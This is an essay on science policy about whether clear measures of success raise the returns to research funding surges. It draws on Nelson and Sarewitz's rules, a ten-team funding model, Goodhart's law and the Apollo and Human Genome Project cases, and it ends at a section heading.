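# Clear measures of success and the returns to funding surges in research

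## The argument and how it can be tested

A funding surge is a steep rise, within a few years, in the money spent on one research problem. Governments have launched most of the famous ones, but foundations and companies also fund them. The extra money pays for more researchers, larger equipment and several lines of attack at once, and sponsors usually promise that it will speed up progress. Some surges have been followed by fast progress. American astronauts reached the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, and the first Covid-19 vaccines went into use within a year of the disease becoming a pandemic. Heavy spending on cancer, Alzheimer's disease and large-scale brain research has brought slower and more disputed gains.

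One explanation is that money speeds up research when people can tell whether the research is working. It is clear whether a Moon landing has succeeded, but "understanding the brain" has no clear end point, so extra money may go to the wrong projects for years before anyone can show it. This matters for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, because the field is now receiving large sums and its researchers have no agreed way to measure their progress. If poor measurement limits the return on a funding surge, better measures should come before much bigger budgets, or at least alongside them, but if something else limits the return, waiting for better measures would waste time.

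### A strong claim and a weak one

People make the claim in a strong form and a weak form, often without noticing the difference. The strong form is that a surge fails without a clear measure of success. This is easy to test in principle, because one surge that plainly succeeded without such a measure would refute it. The weak form is that a clear measure raises the return on extra money. A success without a measure would not refute this, since the same surge might have done better with one. Testing the weak form therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The weak form also has to specify how much a measure raises returns, because a two per cent increase would make it true but of little use to someone deciding how to spend a billion dollars.

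The word "measure" can refer to a success criterion or a progress measure. A success criterion is a test, stated in advance, that shows whether the work has reached its goal. A progress measure is a quantity that people track along the way. A field can have one without the other. Mathematicians knew for more than three centuries that a valid proof or a counterexample would settle Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody in 1900 could have told how close they were to either. Road safety officials count deaths every year, but no particular count marks the end of their work. A funder who must decide in the third year whether to continue needs a progress measure, because even a perfect success criterion will not help much with that decision.

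The measure of success can also differ from the aim. A proxy is something that people measure in place of the aim because it is easier or quicker to observe, and its validity is the degree to which it tracks the aim. For example, the number of newly approved drugs is a proxy for better health. As Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* points out, that number can rise without much public benefit, because few patients can afford the new drugs or because their prices push up insurance premiums for everyone. Citation counts have a similar weakness as a proxy for scientific advance, since a fashionable paper can collect many citations before its line of work turns out to be unproductive. Both counts are precise, but a funding surge could have a very precise measure of success with very little validity.

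### Nelson's question and the three rules

The idea goes back to the American economist Richard Nelson's *Intellectualizing about the moon-ghetto metaphor* (1974) and his book *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). Nelson asked why a society that could put people on the Moon could not give many of its citizens safety, health and good schooling. As Issues in Science and Technology's *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* summarises it, part of his answer was that society lacked strong know-how about socially entangled problems. Such know-how is hard to build where researchers have no promising lines of inquiry, and where people disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it. The people behind the lunar programme largely agreed on what they wanted, had a decent idea of how to do it, and could easily see what worked. Only part of that explanation concerns measurement, so the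 original argument already included rival explanations.

Nelson later proposed a mechanism in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002). Technologies tend to advance quickly when a strong applied science supports them, but only some fields have such a science. Nelson suggested that being able to run well-defined trials, and to get sharp and reliable feedback from them, helps a field build one. Scurvy is his clearest example. Sailors learned that lime juice prevented it long before anyone knew about vitamins. Lime juice is a well-defined substance, so a crew could hardly get the treatment wrong, and what worked on one ship worked on another.

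Schooling is the opposite case. A teaching method that succeeds in one classroom is hard to describe exactly and hard to reproduce in another. Its lasting effects may be of several kinds and take years to appear. Nelson concluded that spending heavily on improving practice in a field where understanding is weak is "a poor bet", partly because information about whether a new approach works "may be slow in coming and inconclusive". That comes close to the strong claim, although he was mainly concerned with weak understanding. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) again contrasted the great advances against disease with the meagre progress in educating children, and added global warming to the list of problems where people badly need new technology but have found it hard to develop.

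In December 2008, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, turned the argument into three rules for deciding when research can be expected to fix a social problem quickly, and published them in *Nature*. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes the rules. Nelson and Sarewitz contrast vaccination with the teaching of reading throughout.

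1. The technology must embody most of the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine deals with almost all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it works reliably even within a health system that Sarewitz and Nelson called "notoriously dysfunctional". No comparably effective technology or method exists for teaching children to read.
2. People must be able to assess the effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria. The benefit of vaccines is plain enough for doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators to coordinate around it. In reading, no method or theory has achieved lasting or widespread dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence of improved efficacy even over a century.
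3. Research contributes most decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccines have had one for more than two centuries, since an origin in trial and error and folk wisdom, and later work has built on it. Researchers on reading are still trying to find out how people do or do not learn.

The rule about unambiguous criteria is the claim about measurement. The rules about cause and effect and about a technical core are rival explanations, since either might account for the success of vaccination without measurement. Vaccination meets all three rules and the teaching of reading meets none, so comparing them cannot show which rule explains the difference. Where the rules are not met, Sarewitz and Nelson advised funders to expect no success in the short or medium term and to present the research as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure,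 which is a milder claim than saying the money is lost.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, asked whether the rules state requirements or only advantages. They concluded that the rules are not sufficient for technological advance, because chance plays too large a part, and that they are not necessary either. Their counterexample is the electric battery, which Alessandro Volta invented without a body of understanding behind it or a standard core to build on. The battery is a good counterexample to two of the rules, but not to the one about clear criteria, because anyone could see whether it produced a current.

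Almudi and colleagues then recast the rules as a screening formula. Experts score a technology between 0 and 1 on each rule, and a function combines the three scores into one rating of promise. Among other properties, they required the function to satisfy monotonicity, meaning that a higher score on any rule never lowers the rating, which resembles the weak form of the measurement claim. They also required a "veto axiom", meaning that a zero on any rule makes the whole rating zero, which resembles the strong form. Multiplying the three scores together satisfies both properties. Under that version, a technology that scores 0.9 on both cause and effect and its technical core gains 0.405 in its rating when the clarity of its criteria rises from 0.5 to 1, while one that scores 0.1 on both gains only 0.005. If the conditions combine this way, better measurement substantially improves a field's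 promise only when the field already does well on the other two conditions.

### What a measure might do

A clear measure of success could raise the return on new money in four ways. The most obvious is that it could help funders and researchers choose between approaches. Nelson described technological advance as an evolutionary process in which many efforts compete and selection comes afterwards. Selection requires results that people can compare, preferably early and cheaply. Aircraft designers could use wind tunnels, and chemical engineers could use pilot plants, to reject bad designs without building them at full scale. A funding surge multiplies the number of attempts that need to be sorted in this way.

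A measure can also coordinate teams that never meet. If everyone knows the target and each part of the job has its own test, a group working on one part does not need constant instructions from the centre. Sarewitz and Nelson made a similar point when they connected the clear benefits of vaccines with the cooperation of many separate institutions. Agreement matters more than precision for coordination, so a rough test that all the teams accept may do more good than a precise one that half of them reject.

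When a measure is used for accountability, the interests of funders and researchers diverge. A funder cannot watch the daily work of two hundred laboratories, but with a measure it can stop paying those that deliver nothing. Researchers whose grants depend on the measure then have a reason to raise their scores in whatever way is easiest, so a measure that worked well for sorting ideas among colleagues may become unreliable.

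The last route is political. Large programmes take years but legislatures vote on budgets annually, and a clear measure of success can help sustain funding. Vaccination has faced moral and practical opposition from its earliest use, and Sarewitz and Nelson attributed its long advance partly to effectiveness that is hard to argue against. But a measure only has to persuade people to have this effect, so an impressive but unsound number could keep money flowing to the wrong work for a long time. The public may not even ask for results. According to *Does Science Policy Matter?* in Issues in Science and Technology, interested citizens tend to treat changes in research budgets as surrogates for progress towards the goals that the research is meant to serve.

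### A worked example with ten teams

A simple calculation can show how much a measure helps in choosing between approaches. Suppose ten teams each receive $10m. One has the right idea and produces 10 units of progress, and the other nine produce 1 unit each, for a total of 19 units from $100m. The funder then has $300m for the next round. If it spreads the money evenly, each team receives $30m and produces three times as much as before, for a total of 57 units.

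The alternative is to give the whole sum to the team that scores best on some measure. If that is the best team, it has thirty times its old budget and produces 300 units, while any other team would produce 30. If p is the chance that the measure picks the best team, the expected yield is 300p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 270p.

At p = 0.1 this comes to 57 units, the same as the even split, because a measure that finds the best team one time in ten is no better than picking one of the ten teams at random. Below 0.1, the funder would do better to ignore the measure. Above 0.1, the yield rises quickly. With a measure that is right only one time in five, it is already 84 units, nearly 50% more than the even split.

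This assumes constant returns, meaning that thirty times the money brings thirty times the progress. Real teams run short of good people and good ideas, and there is a limit to how much new money they can turn into useful work (their absorptive capacity). If a team's output instead grows with the square root of its budget, four times the money brings twice the progress.

| How the funder allocates $300m | Units, constant returns | Units, square-root returns |
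|---|---|---|
| Even split among ten teams | 57 | 32.9 |
| All to one team, p = 0 | 30 | 5.5 |
| All to one team, p = 0.1 | 57 | 10.4 |
| All to one team, p = 0.2 | 84 | 15.3 |
| All to one team, p = 0.5 | 165 | 30.1 |
| All to one team, p = 1 | 300 | 54.8 |

If returns grow with the square root of funding, the measure has to be right about 56 per cent of the time before concentrating the money beats spreading it. Backing three or four teams instead of one would weaken this result, but how accurate a measure has to be still depends heavily on how much money the winners can use.

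The example supports the weak claim but not the strong one. With constant returns, tripling the budget and spreading it blindly still triples the output, from 19 units to 57. A surge without a measure achieves less here than it could have, but it does not fail. The strong claim requires a further assumption, for instance that teams without feedback produce nothing of value, however many there are.

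### When people aim at the measure

The argument so far treats p as a fixed property of the measure, but in practice p changes once money depends on the measure. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in writing about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities try to use it for control. Goodhart's law has since come to mean, more broadly, that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for improving it. This happens because a proxy usually tracks the aim as a result of how people behaved before anyone paid them for the proxy. Once they are rewarded for it, they find ways to raise the proxy without advancing the aim.

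In the ten-team example, the team with the right idea may be busy pursuing it while one of the other nine concentrates on raising its score. If that happens often enough, p drops below 0.1 and the measure becomes worse than a lottery. A surge makes this more likely, because the large sum that makes a good measure valuable also raises the reward for corrupting it. The top scorer receives $300m under the winner-takes-all rule, compared with $30m under an even split.

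The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved a related result in 1991 that does not require anybody to cheat. In the simplest case of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The worker finds both tasks equally tiring and will willingly work some hours without a bonus. On a flat wage, the worker has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, the worker will move all the hours to it, because doing so raises pay without making the work more tiring. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is therefore zero. They used schools as an illustration, since teachers whose pay depends on test scores have reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not capture.

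Research has many unmeasured tasks of this kind, such as checking a result that looks too good, reporting what did not work, or asking whether the measure is still meaningful. Suppose that chasing the score reduces the chosen team's real output by 30 per cent. With constant returns, the measure must now identify the best team 19 per cent of the time to match the even split, up from 10 per cent. A fairly good measure can still beat the even split despite this loss, but a poor one cannot.

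Both results apply more to some measures than to others. When the thing measured is the aim itself, or very close to it, raising the score also advances the aim. The danger grows as the thing measured gets further from the aim.

### Why the historical evidence is weak

The claim is causal, and it is hard to test with historical cases. The Issues in Science and Technology essay on moonshots says that a proper evaluation of a surge would need a rigorous account of what would have happened without it, a way to measure how much that differs from what did happen, and an understanding of how publicly funded research contributes to the difference. Existing outcome measures are narrow, and the causal links are speculative. The essay treats each moonshot as a nearly unique event, better suited to individual study than to statistical analysis.

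There are also very few cases, and people picked them after learning how they ended. The word "moonshot", for example, comes from a project that succeeded. Surges with middling results are rarely cited, so the well-known cases tend to be either triumphs or disappointments. Hindsight distorts judgments about the goals as well, because a successful project's goal tends to look as though it had been clear from the start, while critics can nearly always find some vagueness in the founding documents of a project that failed.

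The claim is also hard to test because several causes operate at once, and there are about as many candidate causes as cases. In *Public R&D and social challenges*, Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) gave reasons for the success of Apollo and of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, that go well beyond measurement. Both projects aimed at a particular technological capability and ended on achieving it, which fits the claim. But the agency paying for the work was also the user of the result, the federal government supplied all the money, and the new technology did not have to displace existing products backed by powerful interests. The European Commission (2024) adds centralised decisions and strong leadership as common features of the classic missions. Boston Review's *Back Down to Earth* stresses public enthusiasm, which the Moon programme and the American vaccine programme both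 enjoyed.

Nelson's account of feedback raises a more awkward problem. He thought clear results come most easily where a technique is well defined, works the same way in different places, and is not overwhelmed by outside influences. These properties also make a problem easier to solve, so a clear measure may be a sign that a problem is tractable and do little itself to help solve it. Fields that adopted a measure partway through, while their subject matter stayed the same, therefore provide better evidence than fields that had one from the beginning.

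### Questions to put to each case

The same five questions, asked of every surge, make it harder to fit each story to its ending.

1. What did people count? The answer should separate the success criterion from any progress measure, since a programme with a famous finishing line may have had little to steer by on the way there.
2. Who could check it? A result that rivals or outsiders can verify is harder to inflate than one that only the grantees can see.
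3. How close was the measure to the aim? This is the question of validity, and Goodhart's law and the Holmström–Milgrom result both make it more pressing as the sums grow. Nelson complained that economics, his own discipline, can become precise only by moving to an arena far simpler than the one people care about.
4. Did the measure come before the money? A criterion that researchers settle on after seeing their results cannot have guided the spending. Even contests with explicit rules can drift: Foray and colleagues report that the organisers of a prize for highly fuel-efficient cars, the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, revised the criteria for winning on several occasions.
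5. What else was in place? Existing technology, scientific understanding, a committed buyer and public support all belong here, and so does what happened when the surge ended. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stood nearly still. The success rate for grant applications fell from 30 per cent to 12 per cent, and many young researchers whom the boom had drawn in spent years in low-paid temporary posts. A clearer measure of medical progress would not by itself have created jobs for them.

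A funding surge that did well without an agreed measure counts against the strong claim. A surge that did badly with a precise, widely accepted measure does not by itself refute the weak claim, but it is a reason to examine the third question, because a clear measure can still track the wrong thing.

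## The Moon landing and its single test of success

Apollo, the American programme that put people on the Moon, is the usual example given by people who say that a clear goal makes a funding surge work. It is also one half of Nelson's contrast between the Moon and the ghetto. *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (Logsdon, 1970) records that on 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the country to commit itself, "before this decade is out", to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to earth".

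Kennedy set the task, the deadline and the condition that the astronaut come home alive. One successful trip would be enough, because he did not ask for scientific results, a second landing or a permanent base. The deadline allowed NASA to work backwards from the end of 1969 and see whether it was running late. In 1962 two engineers at Bell Aerosystems proposed sending an astronaut on a one-way trip, to live on the surface until NASA had built a craft that could fetch him. Because Kennedy required a safe return, that mission would not have counted until the astronaut was back on Earth.

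Outsiders could check the result. Hundreds of millions of people watched the landing on television in July 1969, and the Soviet government, which had the most to gain from exposing a fraud, never disputed it.

### The size of the surge

The United States spent $25.8bn on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309bn in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Adjusting for inflation understates the commitment, because the American economy was much smaller then. Dreier calculated in *A new accounting for Apollo* that a project taking the same share of national output would have cost about $641bn in 2019.

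*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's budget rose from $744m in 1961 to $5.9bn in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent of federal spending. It also reports that NASA's staff grew from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, while the number of people working for its contractors grew from 30,500 to 376,700. NASA could absorb so much money so quickly largely because it bought the work from an aerospace industry that was already building missiles and aircraft. A field without such an industry would have struggled to do anything useful with an eightfold increase in five years.

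### How the deadline shaped decisions

The first big technical decision was how to get there. One option was a single enormous rocket that would send a complete spacecraft to the surface and back. Another was to launch the spacecraft in parts on smaller rockets and join them in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, campaigned for lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main craft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down to the surface and returned. Because the fuel and heat shield for the journey home would stay in orbit, one Saturn V rocket could launch everything. The drawback was that the two craft would have to find each other and dock a quarter of a million miles from Earth, and nobody had yet docked two spacecraft.

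Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket team and had preferred assembly in Earth orbit, changed his mind in June 1962 because he thought Houbolt's method offered the best chance of landing within the decade. NASA announced the choice the following month, over the objections of Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Assembly in Earth orbit would have given NASA more knowledge it could use for later space stations, but that advantage was irrelevant to Kennedy's criterion.

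Managers could not wait for the landing in 1969 to learn whether they were on course, so NASA gave each series of flights a set of skills to demonstrate, rather than tracking progress with a single number. Project Mercury, which was already under way when Kennedy spoke, had to put a person into orbit, find out whether he could function there and bring him back. Project Gemini, approved in December 1961, had to show that crews could stay up for as long as a lunar trip would take, dock with another craft and work outside. The crew of Gemini 7 stayed in orbit for fourteen days in 1965, and the crew of Gemini 8 made the first docking in 1966. Working outside proved harder than expected, and no astronaut did it without exhausting himself until the last flight. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) recounts that NASA also launched 21 robotic missions to the Moon in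 seven years, partly because some scientists feared that a lander would sink into the surface. All of these were pass-or-fail tests of something the landing required, so their validity was high.

Even so, an internal review in September 1963 put the chance of meeting the deadline at about one in ten. George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, responded by changing how NASA tested the Saturn V. Von Braun's engineers usually flew the first stage with dummy stages on top, then replaced the dummies one at a time once it worked. Mueller ordered them to fly all three working stages from the first launch. If the first stage failed, they would lose the other two and learn nothing about them, but success would save several flights. The first launch, in November 1967, went well. On the second, two engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart, yet NASA put a crew on the next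 Saturn V and sent it around the Moon.

The pressure to keep to the schedule was also dangerous. On 27 January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at high pressure and a good deal of flammable material, and the crew could not open the inward-opening hatch in time. Because the rocket had no fuel in it, NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous. Gene Kranz, a flight director, told his staff afterwards that they had cared too much about the schedule and had ignored problems they could see every day.

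This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts when an employer can measure only one of two tasks. Managers knew how many weeks the spacecraft was behind, but they had no comparable figure for how likely it was to catch fire. The deadline was probably not the only cause, since NASA had used pure oxygen throughout Mercury and Gemini without a fire in flight and had grown used to it. NASA redesigned the hatch, removed much of the flammable material, changed the cabin air used on the pad, and did not fly another crew for twenty months. It still met the deadline, and the three deaths did not count against it under Kennedy's wording of the goal.

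### What else explains the success

The clear goal explains much about how NASA worked. Engineers who disagreed about rockets and orbits had a common standard for settling the argument, and managers had a reason to refuse additions that would not help with the landing. It is harder to say whether the goal explains why the programme succeeded, because Kennedy had picked one that his advisers already thought the country could reach.

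On 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". His memo suggested a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon and a landing. NASA had been studying a landing since 1959, and by February 1961 one of its task forces had concluded that it was feasible by 1967. Von Braun favoured a landing because it would require rockets about ten times as powerful as the ones the Soviet Union had, so the Soviet lead would matter less. Work on the engines that would lift the Saturn V had begun in the 1950s. Logsdon concluded that the landing required no "technological breakthroughs" and that engineers only had to extend capabilities they were already developing or studying.

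The same search produced a goal that was both clear and feasible, so we cannot tell from Apollo alone how much each quality contributed to its success. Logsdon thought that if Kennedy had asked for something that depended on changing people's behaviour, his advisers could not have told him nearly as precisely whether it would work.

A Moon landing was just as easy to check in December 1960, when President Eisenhower told NASA that he would not approve any project aimed at one. His science advisers had put the cost at between $34bn and $46bn, and he did not think the scientific knowledge would justify it. Over the next five months, Kennedy took office and the state of the Cold War changed. Gagarin's flight embarrassed the United States, and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba followed within a week. Wiesner recalled Kennedy saying that he would have chosen a spectacle on Earth if one had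 been as dramatic and convincing as space.

Logsdon listed four conditions for repeating a decision like this one: a project known to be technologically feasible, enough earlier debate to show who would support it, a crisis or similar occasion, and leaders willing and able to use that occasion. He did not list a clear measure of success, although he took for granted that such an undertaking has a specific objective and a timetable.

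The other rival explanation for Apollo's success is money. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, when NASA was still solving the hardest design problems. The Planetary Society argues that this early funding helped ensure success, and that most later NASA programmes missed their original schedules because they lacked it.

### The same goal with less money

Later presidents have repeatedly tried to send people back to the Moon. On 20 July 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the landing, George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative. He wanted a space station, a return to the Moon "to stay" and then a journey to Mars. A new landing would have been as easy to verify as the first, but "to stay" has no obvious end point, and Bush at first gave no dates. NASA's planning report, the 90-Day Study, included an option that would have put people on the Moon by 2001. But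 the agency's proposal came to $541bn, and according to The Space Review's *Aiming for the Moon, crashing on Earth*, many members of the panel that examined it thought the study totally unrealistic. The same article concludes that the study "almost certainly killed" whatever slim chance the initiative had. In *Mars Wars*, Hogan (2007) blamed the failure on a flawed policy process that never produced an option Congress might have accepted, and denied that tight budgets had made it inevitable.

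The initiative never received the large sums, so it cannot show what a funding surge with a clear goal achieves. It does cast doubt on the idea that a clear measure of success helps to sustain political support.

George W. Bush's Vision for Space Exploration, announced in 2004, set a checkable task with a deadline, to return humans to the Moon by 2020. This time NASA spent about $9bn on new rockets and spacecraft. But a review panel found in 2009 that under the existing budget NASA could not afford a lunar lander until well into the 2030s, if ever, and President Obama ended the plan the next year.

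Artemis, the current programme, began in 2017 and has gone further. It has averaged about $6bn a year, against Apollo's peak of roughly $42bn in comparable dollars. In March 2026, Dreier projected that Artemis would cost about $105bn by its first landing, compared with $290bn for Apollo. Some of the saving comes from commercial rockets and facilities that Apollo did not have. However, Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years, while Artemis received much the same amount every year, regardless of the problems its engineers faced. NASA also lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025.

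The first two Artemis flights were more than three years apart, in November 2022 and April 2026, and the second took four astronauts around the Moon. NASA had planned to land astronauts on the third, but in February 2026 its administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed that flight to a docking test in Earth orbit. Scientific American reported that two landing attempts would follow in 2028. Isaacman was copying Apollo's smaller steps. "We didn't go right to Apollo 11," he said, as quoted in The Space Review.

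*Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reported from Isaacman's email to staff that by September the test flight was about three months behind schedule, and that summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario". In late October NASA still had no firm launch date, but it was still aiming to land in 2028. It would use testing to choose between the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). NASA also has a rival again in China, which Isaacman expects to be able to land astronauts within three years, according to the speech reproduced in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026).

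Programmes to return people to the Moon have also had a clear test of success, and so far none has met it. A clear test is therefore not enough for a programme to succeed. We cannot tell from this comparison whether Apollo would have failed without one, because no government has spent as much as Apollo cost on a vague lunar goal.

### What the landing was worth

Kennedy's criterion could show whether NASA had reached the Moon, but not whether the trip was worth the money. While the programme was under way, the mathematician Warren Weaver listed what its estimated $30bn could buy instead, including ten new medical schools, endowments for 200 colleges and the training of 50,000 scientists. The landing was also a proxy for Kennedy's political aim of gaining prestige in the contest with the Soviet Union, which was far harder to measure.

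Once NASA had passed the test, its support fell. It landed five more crews and cancelled the last three planned missions. In its budget proposal in 1973, NASA stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and asked for no more money. From 1975 until the end of the century, its share of federal spending stayed between about 0.75 and 1 per cent. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the agency ended up with a smaller budget than steady growth would have given it.

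Supporters of new "moonshots" often say that Apollo paid for itself by making the wider economy more productive. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested this with data on manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. NASA sought out firms that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway, so comparing places with and without NASA contracts would have been misleading. Kantor and Whalley instead used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technology a space programme needed, and American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in it. They then compared the growth of those industries, before and after the space race began, with that of other industries and of the same industries elsewhere.

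Employment, capital and output in the favoured industries grew by roughly 35 to 50 per cent relative to other industries. But Kantor and Whalley found little sign that the gains spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and firms became larger without becoming much more productive. Slower effects should have appeared by the late 1980s, but Whalley says in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the long-run effects were not much bigger.

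They also estimated a fiscal multiplier, the extra local output that follows from each dollar of government spending, of about 0.3. Florida State University (2026) gives 0.6 to 0.8 as typical of government spending in general. The 2023 draft put the multiplier at 1.6, so the exact number deserves some caution, but they found no local technological spillovers in either version. They also warned in the draft that the estimates probably understate the benefits, because they leave out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, the spread of technology abroad, and everything outside manufacturing.

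## The Human Genome Project and the counting of bases

DNA stores genetic information in the order of four chemical units, the bases A, C, G and T. Each base on one of its two strands pairs with a base on the other, so biologists measure the length of DNA in base pairs, or simply in bases. One copy of the human genome, all the DNA in a cell's nucleus, is about 3 billion bases long. Sequencing DNA means finding the order of its bases. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American effort, researchers break the DNA into pieces, read each piece, and use computers to fit the readings together.

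The Human Genome Project, an international programme to sequence the whole human genome, began in October 1990 with a plan to take 15 years and ended in April 2003. Unlike Apollo's managers, its managers could track progress with a single number, the count of bases that laboratories had finished, and they knew the total they had to reach.

### Budget and targets

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy paid the American share. The Department of Energy's *Budget* shows that their spending rose from $28m in 1988 to $164m in 1992 and $437m in 2003. The total was about $3.8bn, or $2.7bn in 1991 dollars, which NHGRI (2003) compared with an original estimate of $3bn. Most of it paid for things other than reading human DNA, such as maps of the chromosomes, new technology, and the genomes of simpler organisms like yeast. NHGRI estimates that the first draft of the human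 sequence cost about $300m worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150m.

The two agencies published their first targets in *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). They replaced these targets after only three years because researchers by then understood the work in much more detail, as Collins and Galas explained in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos, Jordan and colleagues, 1998) set the last round of targets. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* lists the final results.

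| Target set in | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Methods that could sequence DNA for $0.50 a base, by 1995 | Large centres averaged about $0.50 in October 1998 |
| 1993 | 80m bases from all organisms by 1998 | 291m by October 1998, of which 180m were human |
| 1998 | 500m finished bases a year, at $0.25 each or less, by 2003 | Over 1,400m a year, at under $0.09 each, by November 2002 |
| 1998 | Working draft of at least 90% of the genome by the end of 2001 | Announced in June 2000 |
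| 1998 | Complete human sequence by the end of 2003 | Announced in April 2003, with gaps |

A base counted as finished only if the sequence around it had at most one error in 10,000 bases. Two people's genomes differ at roughly one base in 1,000, so at that error rate most of the differences found between sequences would be real. The rule also prevented laboratories from raising their totals of finished bases by sequencing carelessly.

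The count of finished bases was a poor guide to the project's progress. By October 1998 the agencies had spent nearly half of what they would eventually spend, yet laboratories around the world had finished only about 6 per cent of the human sequence. Much of the early money had gone into maps and methods, which added few bases at the time but made the later sequencing possible, so a straight-line projection would have wrongly suggested that the project was failing. Cost per base was an earlier sign of real difficulty. Participants at a planning workshop in 1993 had hoped to reach $0.25 by 1998, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but the large centres were still paying twice that.

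### How funders used the count

NHGRI gave the large sequencing centres cooperative agreements instead of ordinary grants. An ordinary NIH grant requires one progress report a year and gives officials little say in the work. Under a cooperative agreement, officials could compare centres and adjust their plans as the technology changed. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) describes reports that covered how many readings a centre attempted, how many passed quality control, and their length and cost.

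NHGRI concentrated its funding in a few centres. In 1996 it divided $23m among eight centres, and the three that would later dominate received about half. By 1999 those three received 83 per cent of a budget of about $130m. One of them had started with $1.1m. Three other centres, which had together received 40 per cent of the money in 1996, received nothing from 1999 onwards.

This looks much like the ten-team example, in which a funder tries several teams and then backs the best. But Wetterstrand and LoTempio do not name the centres, so outsiders cannot match each centre's budget to its output. NHGRI also began collecting costs in a standard form only in October 2001, after most of the concentration had taken place. *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* (Schloss, 2026) quotes Elke Jordan, the institute's former deputy director, who recalled that the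 "weeding out of centers" was largely a matter of peer review, in which outside scientists learned to tell which groups could work at scale. Big centres also sequenced each base more cheaply because of their size, so concentrating the money could have lowered costs even if reviewers had chosen among competent groups at random.

Outsiders could check the output because laboratories released it freely. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the leaders of the main sequencing groups agreed to put any assembled stretch of more than one or two thousand bases into a public database within 24 hours. They extended these rules, now known as the Bermuda principles, to other organisms in 1998. The rules were mainly meant to let every researcher use the sequence immediately, but they also let rivals and funders see how much each centre had produced and look for mistakes in it.

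Counting bases could also discourage centres from developing new methods. Schloss, who ran NHGRI's technology grants, observed that a centre reporting its output several times a year might not want to spend years on an unproven method. The geneticist Richard Myers, who worked on the laboratory side, similarly said that any change to a working production line disrupts production. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem of the unmeasured task. NHGRI dealt with it by funding new methods through separate grants, many of which did not require the holder to produce any sequence.

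### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome within three years. The public laboratories first divided the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew, then broke up and sequenced each piece. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once and use computers to reassemble it. Collins and colleagues warned that this method might cause serious assembly problems, but welcomed the company's plan to release data every quarter.

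The public project sped up. Its October 1998 plan had already brought the completion date forward from 2005 to 2003, and within months its leaders moved the deadline for the working draft from December 2001 to spring 2000. The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* reported that private competitors were "nipping at its heels". Funding rose at the same time. NHGRI's budget for sequencing centres nearly doubled between 1998 and 1999, and figures collected at Stanford University show that the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that funded the largest centre outside the United States, doubled its spending on genomics between 1998 and 2000. The public project and Celera also both bought a new generation of sequencing machines from Celera's sister company. The way of counting bases hardly changed, so it cannot by itself explain the acceleration, although a race would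 have been difficult without it.

The race ended in an arranged tie. On 26 June 2000, President Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome at the White House, standing between Venter and Francis Collins, the director of NHGRI. Each side published its results in February 2001. The two sides still disagreed about who had won, even though their product was easy to count. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's assembly had depended on their data, which the company had been free to download under the Bermuda principles. Celera's scientists denied that it had depended on the data.

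### What "draft" and "finished" meant

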